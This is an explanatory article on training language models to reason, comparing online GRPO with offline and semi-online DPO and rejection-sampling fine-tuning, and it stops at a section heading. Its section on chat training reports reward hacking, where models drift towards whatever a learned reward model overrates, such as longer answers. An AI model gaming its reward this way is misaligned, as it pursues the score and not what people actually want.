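# Online reinforcement learning versus offline preference and rejection-sampling methods for training language models to reason

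## How a model learns from answers that can be checked

A language model first learns from a very large body of text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Its developers then train it further on narrower tasks, a stage called post-training. In mathematics, programming and some kinds of logic puzzle, a program can check whether an answer is right, so nobody needs to write solutions for the model to copy or grade its attempts. The model produces answers, the program marks them, and training adjusts the model based on those marks. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

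Interest in training models on answers that can be checked grew sharply in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that one of them, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the problems of AIME 2024, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, with no worked solutions to imitate during this training. R1-Zero generated new answers throughout its training, which takes a good deal of computing time. Developers can use less by generating and marking a stock of answers once and training on that, or by renewing the stock every so often. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy these alternatives lose, and why.

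### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy is the language model, which assigns probabilities to possible answers to a prompt. We write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The model writes one token at a time, so this probability is a product of next-token probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. All the training methods below raise or lower that logarithm for particular answers.

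A round of training begins with a prompt, say a competition problem whose answer is 204. The model samples several answers, each consisting of reasoning and a final result. DeepSeek sampled 16 per question. Because sampling is random, the answers differ, and some of the results are wrong. A program called a *verifier* then scores each answer. In mathematics it compares the final result with a reference solution, and in programming it runs the code against tests. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) also includes theorem provers as verifiers. The score is the *verifiable reward*, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, though some groups use 1 and -1. The update then changes the model's parameters slightly to make some of the sampled answers more probable and, in some methods, others less so. The process repeats with the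 next batch of prompts, and R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates.

Answers can be hard to check automatically. A correct answer to the same problem may read 0.5, 1/2 or 2/4, so a verifier that compares characters would reject some correct answers. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, avoids this by rewriting the problems so that every answer is a whole number. Training data mostly excludes proofs because no simple program can mark them. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but a model can pick the right option with no useful reasoning. More generally, a verifier of this kind checks only the final answer, so a correct answer reached through a faulty argument earns the full reward. For code, the reliability of the reward depends on the tests. DeepSeek had a model write candidate tests for contest problems that had no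 public ones, then kept the tests that caught the flaws in known incorrect submissions.

### When the model samples, and which answers count

In this loop, the choice of when to generate answers is independent of the choice of which answers to use in the update, though discussions often conflate the two.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, place online and offline training on a single scale. They use two copies of the model, one that learns and one that generates answers. After every $s$ updates, the generating copy receives the learner's current parameters.

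- With $s = 1$ the training is *online*: at every update the answers come from the model as it now is.
- With $s = \infty$ it is *offline*: the starting model (the checkpoint from which the run begins) produces all the answers in advance, and the set never changes.
- Anything between is *semi-online*. The team tried values of 5, 10 and 100.

Offline data can also come from a different model. Answers from the current model are *on-policy*, and answers from an older version or another model are *off-policy*.

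In practice, the boundary between online and semi-online training is not sharp. For R1, DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches with one update for each, so the answers used in the sixteenth update came from a model fifteen updates old. DAPO works the same way. Strictly, this is semi-online training with a small $s$, but nearly everyone calls it online. The delay, called *policy lag*, is small enough for a standard correction to handle.

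The second choice is whether to learn from correct answers only or from both correct and wrong ones. Every combination of the two choices has a working method. In the table, RFT stands for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, DPO for Direct Preference Optimization and GRPO for Group Relative Policy Optimization.

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | RFT on a fixed set | DPO on a fixed set |
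| Semi-online | RFT repeated in rounds | Iterative or semi-online DPO |
| Online | RFT on fresh samples | Online DPO, GRPO |

The bottom row matters for reading the literature because DPO and rejection sampling can each use either stored or fresh answers. DPO began as an offline method, but Lanchantin and colleagues run it online, with new pairs at every step. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) runs rejection sampling online in a version called RAFT, which samples repeatedly from the model during training. Comparing online GRPO with offline DPO changes both the loss and whether the answers are fresh, so the result can't show which change made the difference. A comparison of GRPO with offline RFT is even harder to interpret, because RFT also discards the wrong answers.

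### Imitating the accepted answers

The methods differ mathematically in their *loss*, the quantity that training reduces. The same example can illustrate all three: a model samples 8 answers to a single prompt, and 2 of them are correct.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the simplest. Sample several answers, keep the correct ones, and train the model to imitate them exactly as if a person had written them. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of accepted prompt-answer pairs, training minimises

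$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

In the example, the two correct answers enter $\mathcal{D}$ and the other six are discarded. Each accepted answer has weight 1 in training, and each rejected answer has weight 0. The probability of the rejected answers may still fall a little, because probabilities must sum to one and training raises the probability of the accepted answers.

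As a side effect, the formula weights the training set towards problems the model can already solve, unless someone caps the number of answers kept per prompt. A prompt the model solves in 7 of 8 attempts contributes seven answers, while a hard prompt it solves only once contributes one.

RFT becomes a form of reinforcement learning when it is run online. The model generates fresh samples, each receives a reward of 1 or 0, and training raises each sample's log-probability in proportion to its reward. This is the plainest form of Reinforce, the classical policy-gradient method, so imitation and reinforcement learning are more alike than their names suggest. Xiong and colleagues describe rejection sampling as arguably the most basic reinforcement learning algorithm for this stage of training.

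### The DPO loss

DPO came out of chat training, where the raw material is people's preferences between two answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual aim in that field, which is to obtain high reward without straying far from a frozen *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a copy of the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

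KL here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has a known exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Turn that equation round and the reward becomes a function of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

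The last term contains a sum over every possible answer, which is hopeless to compute. Happily it depends only on the prompt. The standard model of preferences, due to Bradley and Terry, uses just the difference between two rewards, so the awkward term cancels. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ what remains is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

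where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Minimising it raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. There is no separate reward model to train, and nothing to sample during the run.

When a verifier replaces human judges, "preferred" means correct and "rejected" means wrong. The example's 8 answers, 2 correct and 6 wrong, allow 12 such pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues pick one pair at random, which leaves one correct answer and five wrong ones unused. They also tried averaging the loss over all pairs and saw no substantial change.

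At the first update the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. The gradient raises the log-probability of the correct answer and lowers that of the wrong one with equal weight, $\beta/2$ each. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and that after some training the log-probability of the correct answer has risen by 2 while that of the wrong one has dropped by 3. The term in brackets is now $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, the loss is about 0.47, and the weight on the pair has shrunk from $0.5\beta$ to about $0.38\beta$. Pairs the model already separates well therefore count for less. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important, since a version without it could make the model degenerate.

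Because the loss depends only on the margin between the two answers, it can fall even while the correct answer becomes less probable, provided the wrong answer's probability falls faster. Some groups add an imitation term on the correct answer to guard against this. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit from the term in their online and semi-online runs on mathematics, because the correct answers did not lose much probability in those runs. The loss also never reaches zero, so widening the margin always lowers it a little more, even though a verifier marks answers only as right or wrong. On a fixed set of pairs, only $\beta$, the shrinking weights and the end of the run limit how far the model widens the margin.

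### The GRPO loss

GRPO is a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which was long the default algorithm for this kind of work. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect, and reinforces answers that earn more than predicted. The critic is often about as large as the model. GRPO drops the critic and instead compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. Training on verifiable rewards began with PPO, and DeepSeek-R1 then made GRPO popular, according to *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026). GRPO was still the dominant algorithm among the trained models that *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined.

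Take a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, and let $\bar r$ be the average of their rewards and $d$ the standard deviation. An answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ then has the *advantage*

$$A_i = (r_i - \bar r)/d.$$

In the example, the rewards are two ones and six zeros. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. The eight advantages sum to zero. Scoring wrong answers -1 instead of 0 would give the same advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes any such shift or stretch in the rewards.

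The advantages depend on how hard the prompt is for the model. If 1 of 8 answers is correct, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven wrong answers gets -0.38. If 7 of 8 are correct, each correct answer gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets -2.65. A rare success on a hard prompt, or a rare failure on an easy one, therefore has a strong effect on the model's update.

Every token of an answer receives the same advantage, whether it carried the decisive step or was a comma. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The contribution of that token, which training *maximises*, is

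$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big).$$

At the first update after sampling, $\rho$ is 1 everywhere and the expression amounts to weighting log-probabilities by the advantage. Clipping takes effect when several updates reuse one batch. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a correct answer stops contributing to the update once it is 20% more probable than it was at sampling time, and a token in a wrong answer stops once it is 20% less probable. This limits how far one batch can move the model based on answers it may no longer give.

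The clip restricts increases in probability more for unlikely tokens than for likely ones, as *DAPO* shows with a small calculation. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the limit for a token with probability 0.9 is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Unlikely tokens might lead the model to a new approach, so *DAPO* raises the upper $\varepsilon$ to 0.28 and leaves the lower one unchanged. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, which allows an elevenfold rise.

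GRPO now has several variants, so two papers that both report using it may not have run quite the same algorithm. The original loss subtracts a KL penalty for drifting from a reference model, the same idea as in DPO. DeepSeek kept the penalty with a tiny coefficient of 0.001 and updated the reference model every 400 steps. DAPO drops the penalty, on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from where it began. The original loss also averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over answers, which gives each token in a long answer less weight; DAPO weights all tokens equally. Lanchantin and colleagues omit both the length averaging and the division by the standard deviation, so the example gives +0.75 and -0.25.

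The rows below give the weight each method puts on the log-probability of each answer in the example, at the first update and before any averaging. The signs and zeros can be compared across rows, but the sizes cannot, because each method has its own learning rate.

| | The 2 correct answers | The 6 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | +1 each | 0 |
| DPO, one pair | $+\beta/2$ for one, 0 for the other | $-\beta/2$ for one, 0 for five |
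| GRPO | +1.73 each | -0.58 each |

Researchers disagree about whether giving wrong answers negative weight improves training, and the evidence is more mixed than GRPO's popularity would lead one to expect.

### Groups with nothing to compare

If all eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 1, every reward equals the mean, and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny number to the standard deviation, as *Structure Over Scale* (2026) does, to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The advantages are also zero if all eight answers are wrong. DPO can't use either group, because it needs a correct and a wrong answer to make a pair. With both methods, the model learns nothing from the eight generations. RFT also gets nothing from a fully wrong group, but it trains the model to imitate all eight answers in a fully correct one.

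Groups of answers to the same problem are often uniform, meaning all correct or all wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of 8 is uniform with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. This is about 10% at $p = 0.25$ and about 85% at $p = 0.02$ or $0.98$. Lanchantin and colleagues report that roughly half their mathematics prompts dropped out of each batch because their groups were uniform. The share of fully correct groups also grows as training succeeds, so the effective batch shrinks over the run.

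The DAPO system addresses this with *dynamic sampling*, which keeps drawing prompts until the batch contains only mixed groups. When the team added it to GRPO, after all their other changes, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 42 to 50. This is weak evidence for the size of the effect, since it comes from one sequence of additions on one small benchmark. Dynamic sampling also requires extra generation. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), a report on an open multimodal model, states that it usually means generating three times the training batch and discarding the surplus.

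### Accuracy over several tries, and variety

A model that solves a problem once in four attempts is in one sense bad at it and in another sense able to do it. The measure *pass@k* separates the two: it is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator now in general use. Generate $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

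$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible draws of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. For 2 correct out of 8, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is $1 - 15/70$, or 0.79. The obvious shortcut $1 - (1 - 0.25)^4$ gives 0.68, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. Their own model, Codex, solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred.

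A high pass@k requires varied answers. Variety depends partly on the sampling *temperature*, a setting that flattens or sharpens the next-token probabilities. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 worked best with one attempt per problem and 0.8 worked best with a hundred.

The standard measure of that variety is *entropy*. If the model assigns probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ to the possible next tokens, the entropy is $-\sum p_i \log p_i$. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, and a split of 99 to 1 gives 0.06. Researchers track the average over the tokens of the sampled answers, which tends to fall during training, often steeply. The DAPO team found that in their early runs the answers within some groups became nearly identical. The model then stops sampling alternatives it might have learned from. Near-identical answers also earn identical rewards,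 so their groups again have zero advantage. Lanchantin and colleagues saw entropy collapse on mathematics in every regime except offline DPO. They are cautious about that exception because they measured entropy on the training answers, which the current model does not write in an offline run.

### Chat training and the learned reward model

Most requests to a chatbot, such as for a condolence letter or a holiday plan, have no reference answer for a program to check against. Chat training therefore replaces the verifier with a *reward model*, a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The reward model learns from comparisons in which people, or another language model, choose the better of two answers. Training adjusts the answers' scores, $r_1$ and $r_2$, until $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$ matches the observed chance that the first answer is preferred. DPO in its original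 form trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

The rest of the loop is unchanged. GRPO uses the scores as rewards. For DPO, Lanchantin and colleagues pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Because a network's scores are finely graded, they seldom tie, so almost every prompt yields a usable pair, unlike with the all-or-nothing rewards used for mathematics.

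A reward model only approximates what people value, and a model trained against it will drift towards whatever it overrates. This is called *reward hacking*. Lanchantin and colleagues found that answers grew longer under their reward model, which favoured longer answers. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they are susceptible to hacking in large runs. It did need one for general chat in the final stage of R1, but it limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps because using them for more steps had led to hacking. A verifier can also reward wrong answers, since a program can pass weak tests and still be wrong, but it has no learned preferences to exploit.

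### The main benchmarks

Comparisons of these methods mostly draw on the same few test sets.

- **GSM8K**: school arithmetic in the form of word problems.
- **MATH-500**: 500 competition problems taken from the larger MATH collection.
- **Minerva Math**: quantitative science and mathematics questions at university level.
- **OlympiadBench**: problems from mathematics and science olympiads, in English and Chinese.
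- **AMC23**: the 2023 papers of the American Mathematics Competitions, a step below AIME.
- **AIME**: 30 problems a year with whole-number answers.
- **HumanEval**: 164 hand-written Python tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each.
- **APPS**: 10,000 programming problems, half for training and half for testing, most of which call for a complete program.
- **LiveCodeBench**: contest programming problems sorted by date, so that testers can pick ones newer than a model's training data.
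- **Codeforces**: a competitive programming site whose problems and ratings serve as a measure.
- **AlpacaEval 2.0**: chat prompts, with a language model as judge and a correction for answer length.
- **Arena-Hard**: difficult user requests, again with a language model as judge.

The AIME results below deserve some caution because the test has only 30 problems, each worth more than three percentage points. Researchers average over many samples per problem (32 in DAPO), but that does not make up for the small number of problems. Xiong and colleagues left AIME 2024 out of their comparison because the trend on it was too noisy for every algorithm they tried.

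## The case for sampling afresh at every update

One reason to train online is that a model's mistakes change as it learns. In the example from the previous section, the starting model gave 2 correct answers and 6 wrong ones. Suppose that after several hundred updates it solves the same problem in 6 of 8 attempts. A fresh group then has a mean reward of 0.75 and the same standard deviation as before, 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.75)/0.433 = +0.58$, and each wrong one gets -1.73. An error now counts three times as much as a success, the reverse of the ratio at the start, so training concentrates on the mistakes that remain.

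With a stored set, the eight old answers keep their old weights for the whole run. Training keeps lowering the probability of six wrong answers that the model may no longer give, while the two errors it makes now are not in the set. Under GRPO's clip, a fixed set also eventually stops providing a training signal as more of its tokens reach the limit. Removing the clip restores the signal, but the set still only provides information about old mistakes.

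Fresh sampling also changes which problems are useful. A problem that the starting model hardly ever solves usually yields eight wrong answers, and in a stored set that group stays useless. If practice on other problems raises the success rate to 25%, most fresh groups contain both right and wrong answers, and the model can start learning from the problem. A more theoretical argument is based on how much easier it can be to check a solution than to write one, and it applies mostly to the comparison with chat.

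### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The run that made this view common had a somewhat different motive. *DeepSeek-R1* hypothesizes that human demonstrations limit what a model explores and cap its performance at the level of the people who wrote them, an argument that doesn't cover stored samples from the model itself. To avoid such demonstrations, DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates given answers, and applied GRPO directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base. A short template instructed the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags. The reward was the sum of a correctness score and a score for following this format, weighted equally, and didn't depend on the content of the reasoning.

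Each update used 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The 10,400 updates used about 5.3 million answers but made only 1.6 passes through the questions, so most questions came up once or twice. The final model scored 77.9% on AIME 2024 with single answers. Taking the most common result among 16 answers raised this to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. During training, the answers grew steadily longer, and the model began to check its own steps and try alternatives. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. Part of the late improvement came from DeepSeek doubling the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens after update 8,200, when accuracy and length both jumped.

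Supporters of online training can point out that a set of answers collected from V3 Base at the start would have come from a model that solved fewer than one AIME problem in six, and would presumably have contained few of the long, self-correcting answers that the model wrote later. That is plausible, but DeepSeek did not test it. The obvious control would be to sample answers to all the questions once from V3 Base, mark them, and train on them for the same number of updates. The paper does compare reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a small model imitates a larger one, but there the stored answers come from a stronger model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling afresh. R1-Zero therefore shows that nearly online training can produce a very large gain, but not how much of that gain a stored set would have missed.

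In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in September 2025, Guo, Yang and colleagues attribute R1-Zero's reasoning ability to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power for reinforcement learning. They also report scores for each training stage of R1, the more polished model that followed. R1 scored 59.0% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on a small set of worked conversations, and 74.0% after online training on reasoning problems. It scored 78.1% after supervised fine-tuning on rejection-sampled answers and other data, and 79.8% after a final round of online training. The largest gain came from online training, but an offline stage preserved that gain once online training had produced a good model to sample from.

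### What long online runs achieve

If fresh answers keep supplying new corrections, online training should go on improving a model for a long time. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested how far it goes, in experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They measured the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solved, $R_C$, after an amount of computing $C$, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

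$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the share of problems solved at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs. With $B = 2$, close to the value for the group's best recipe, a run reaches 80% of its possible gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94% at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

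That recipe, ScaleRL, ran for 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 updates on a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half and put the ceiling at 0.645. Three repeats of a shorter run suggested an error of about 0.02 on such estimates. Unlike R1-Zero, this model went through its training problems many times, yet it still improved steadily and predictably. It generated new answers on each pass, whereas an offline run of that length would have reused the same ones.

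As part of their recipe, Khatri and colleagues tracked how often the model solved each problem and permanently dropped any problem once its success rate reached 90%. This raised the level at which performance plateaued, which fits the argument about useful problems. Online training provides up-to-date success rates without extra sampling, whereas a fixed set contains only the starting model's rates.

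However, the experiments don't support sampling at *every* update. The group varied how many updates the learner could run ahead of the model that generated the answers, and a maximum of eight worked best. Two ways of organising this lag reached similar performance ceilings, and the better one mainly got there sooner because it left less of the hardware idle. In a typical run, 64 of the 80 GPUs generated answers and only 16 trained the model, so idle time wasted a lot of computing power.

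Even answers from the newest parameters are not perfectly on-policy, because the generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision reduced the mismatch and raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the group's basic setup, but it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in the finished recipe. Depending on the loss, a small mismatch can evidently do more harm than a lag of several updates.

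Long online runs can also fail. The group's basic version of GRPO became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of its answers hit the length limit. Some methods that led on a small budget had lower ceilings than their rivals, which is a reason to distrust short comparisons of any kind. All the recipes in the study were online or nearly online, so the study can't show whether offline training has a lower ceiling or reaches the same ceiling at a different speed.

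### Online and offline updates to one model

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of training directly in a small study, *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*. They trained one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with six offline losses and two online ones. They froze the model and trained only LoRA adapters, small matrices added to its attention layers, which made it easy to compare the changes each loss produced.

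For the offline methods, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote four answers to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems. SFT imitated all of these answers, right or wrong. Offline GRPO weighted them by their reward relative to the group, without the clip or the probability ratio. The online methods sampled answers from the model being trained. Online GRPO sampled eight per problem over 600 updates. The table gives accuracy in percent when the model always picks its most likely next token. The last column converts the AIME scores into the number of problems solved.

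| | GSM8K | AIME 2026 | AIME problems solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 94.0 | 16.7 | 5 |
| SFT | 87.6 | 6.7 | 2 |
| Offline GRPO | 87.3 | 6.7 | 2 |
| DPO | 94.2 | 13.3 | 4 |
| Online GRPO | 93.7 | 20.0 | 6 |
| Online DAPO | 93.3 | 16.7 | 5 |

The online version of GRPO scores 13 points higher than the offline version on AIME and 6 points higher on GSM8K. At first sight, this is what supporters of online training would predict.

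The AIME gap is four problems, though. If a model solves a share $p$ of similar problems, its score on a test of $n$ problems has a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. On 30 problems, that is 7.3 points for a score of 20% and 4.6 points for a score of 6.7%. The difference of 13.3 points has a standard error of about 8.6, so a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. Comparing the models problem by problem is also inconclusive. Even if online GRPO solved both of the problems that offline GRPO solved, plus four more, an exact test would give a probability of $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 0.125$ that two equally good models would split at least that unevenly.

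The paper's own results for DPO illustrate the noise. The abstract reports 30.0% on AIME 2026, or nine problems solved, while the later table of consistently trained adapters reports 13.3%, or four. The gap between these two figures is larger than the gap between online and offline GRPO. R1-Zero's rise of 62 points is far too large for this kind of error to explain, but the error could explain the four points that R1 gained at its rejection-sampling stage.

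GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the losses there from SFT and offline GRPO are real, with each model solving more than 80 fewer problems than it did before training. But online GRPO didn't improve on the starting model either, losing 0.3 points on GSM8K and gaining one problem on AIME. The experiment found that the online runs did little damage to a model that was already good at this material, while imitating another model's answers did considerable damage.

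The DPO result makes it hard to attribute the difference to fresh sampling. DPO trained on stored answers from the same teacher and preserved the model's accuracy just as well. But it also used a learning rate ten times smaller than the other offline methods and only about 1,800 pairs, compared with about 75,000 answers for the others, so it may have preserved accuracy by changing the model less. The same could be true of online GRPO, which changed the weights about a tenth as much as SFT overall. The paper gives GRPO's learning rate as $1 \times 10^{-6}$ in one passage and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in another. Without runs matched for how much they change the weights, we can't tell from the accuracy figures whether fresh sampling or smaller changes to the model preserved its accuracy.

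Nikolich and colleagues compared the directions of the methods' weight changes by their cosine, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles. SFT and RFT had a cosine of 0.98, which means that discarding the wrong answers hardly altered what the model learned. Offline GRPO had a cosine of about 0.7 with SFT, while online GRPO had a cosine of 0.025. The group concludes that fresh sampling, more than the loss, moves training away from the direction of imitation.

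That may be right, but DPO's change was also nearly at right angles to SFT's, and DPO used no fresh sampling. A different direction also need not mean different behaviour. When the group trained SFT twice with different random seeds, the cosine between the two changes was only 0.07 to 0.36, yet the resulting models behaved in essentially the same way. Online GRPO used the same seed as the other methods, so the seed doesn't explain its low cosine. Still, the result from the two SFT runs makes direction weaker evidence of what a model has learned.

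### Does online training forget less?

Training a model on a new task often damages abilities it already had, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Several groups have argued that online training does much less of this damage. If they are right, online training has an advantage even where an offline method reaches the same accuracy on the new task.

In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal make the best-known version of the claim. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. On each task they compared SFT with GRPO (without a KL penalty) under dozens of settings, then tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks. At equal accuracy on the new task, models trained with GRPO kept nearly all of their old abilities, while those trained with SFT lost a substantial part of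 them. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss of other abilities.

The group found that the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on prompts from the *new* task, predicted forgetting better than any other quantity they tried. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy experiment with images of digits, and 71% with the language models. The size of the weight changes explained only 34% to 58% in the toy experiment, depending on the measure. This counts somewhat against the idea that small updates alone preserved the models in the study by Nikolich and colleagues.

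Why should online training keep the divergence small? Let $p$ be the model's distribution over answers to a prompt, and $p(C)$ the probability that it answers correctly. For any distribution $q$ that contains only correct answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid C)\big) - \log p(C).$$

The second term doesn't depend on $q$. The first is zero when $q$ is the model's own distribution restricted to its correct answers, which is the distribution that rejection sampling produces. So of all the policies that always answer correctly, this one is closest to the original model. In the 8-answer example, $p(C)$ is 0.25 and the distance is $-\log 0.25$, or 1.39. If a teacher always writes the same correct solution, and the model gives that solution a probability of 0.001, the distance is 6.9. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under some simplifying conditions, that policy-gradient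 training ends at the nearest fully correct policy. Their theorem uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, but in the toy experiment the two directions predicted it almost equally well.

A comparison of four methods on the chemistry questions tested whether fresh answers or negative weights on wrong answers protected the model from forgetting. Online training on correct answers alone caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, an offline method that also uses wrong answers, caused about as much as SFT. These results suggest that the source of the answers mattered, rather than the negative weights. However, both offline methods used answers from outside the model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of using stored answers from the effect of using answers the model didn't write.

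Two further experiments suggest that sampling online isn't strictly necessary. In the toy task, SFT on labels chosen to minimise the divergence forgot less than reinforcement learning did. And SFT on the answers of a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. A fixed set of the right answers can evidently protect old abilities, though in the second experiment producing those answers required online training first.

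In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on stored sets of the starting model's own correct answers. The tasks were instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. For a similar gain on the target task, this training caused a much larger drop on other tasks than GRPO did. The formula above suggests that a stored set should also work, but it concerns the whole distribution of correct answers, and a training set contains only a few draws from it. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but then the model fell short of the target accuracy even after more passes through the data. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases, so the penalty doesn't explain GRPO's advantage.

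Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data did help. Chen and colleagues found that this could substantially reduce forgetting, with much less computation than sampling at every update. Their experiments are the better evidence that freshness itself matters for forgetting, because the stored answers were the model's own. They also suggest that answers can be quite stale without doing harm.

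Later tests have narrowed the claim. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined groups of attention heads that carry out particular computations in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning preserved more of these groups than SFT did, but the model learned the new task more slowly, and KL divergence didn't fully predict what it forgot. In robotics, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when a model learned a series of tasks by online reinforcement learning. That result depended on combining a large pretrained model, LoRA and fresh data, and removing any one of them caused severe forgetting.

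The most direct challenge is from Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They suspected that earlier tests had understated forgetting because they used either old datasets, which a model may have seen in pretraining, or a single narrow task. So they trained vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on a sequence of five reasoning tasks released between May and October 2025, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Models trained with standard online reinforcement learning forgot earlier tasks badly.

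Luo and colleagues argue that others measured the divergence on the wrong prompts. A model can stay close to its old behaviour on the new task's prompts and still drift on the old task's, unless the two sets are similar. They prove a bound based on the old prompts. If $H$ is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, $\bar{D}$ is the average divergence per token on the old task, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then accuracy on that task falls by at most $\sqrt{H\bar{D}/2}$. The bound is weak for long reasoning. With answers of 1,000 tokens, guaranteeing a loss of at most ten percentage points requires an average divergence of no more than 0.00002 per token. In their experiments, the usual KL penalty, computed on the new task, failed to prevent forgetting and also slowed learning. Their remedy keeps the online training and adds a penalty for moving the weights that changed most during earlier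 tasks, which reduced forgetting on all three model sizes they tried.

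## The case for refreshing the samples only now and then

In *Retaining by Doing*, a model forgot much less when it generated new answers once per pass through the data than when it trained on a fixed set. Supporters of semi-online training argue that an occasional refresh also brings nearly all the accuracy benefit of online training. A model changes slowly, they say, so the answers it wrote fifty or a hundred updates ago still contain most of the mistakes it makes now, and sampling at every update adds computation for little further gain.

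### Training in rounds

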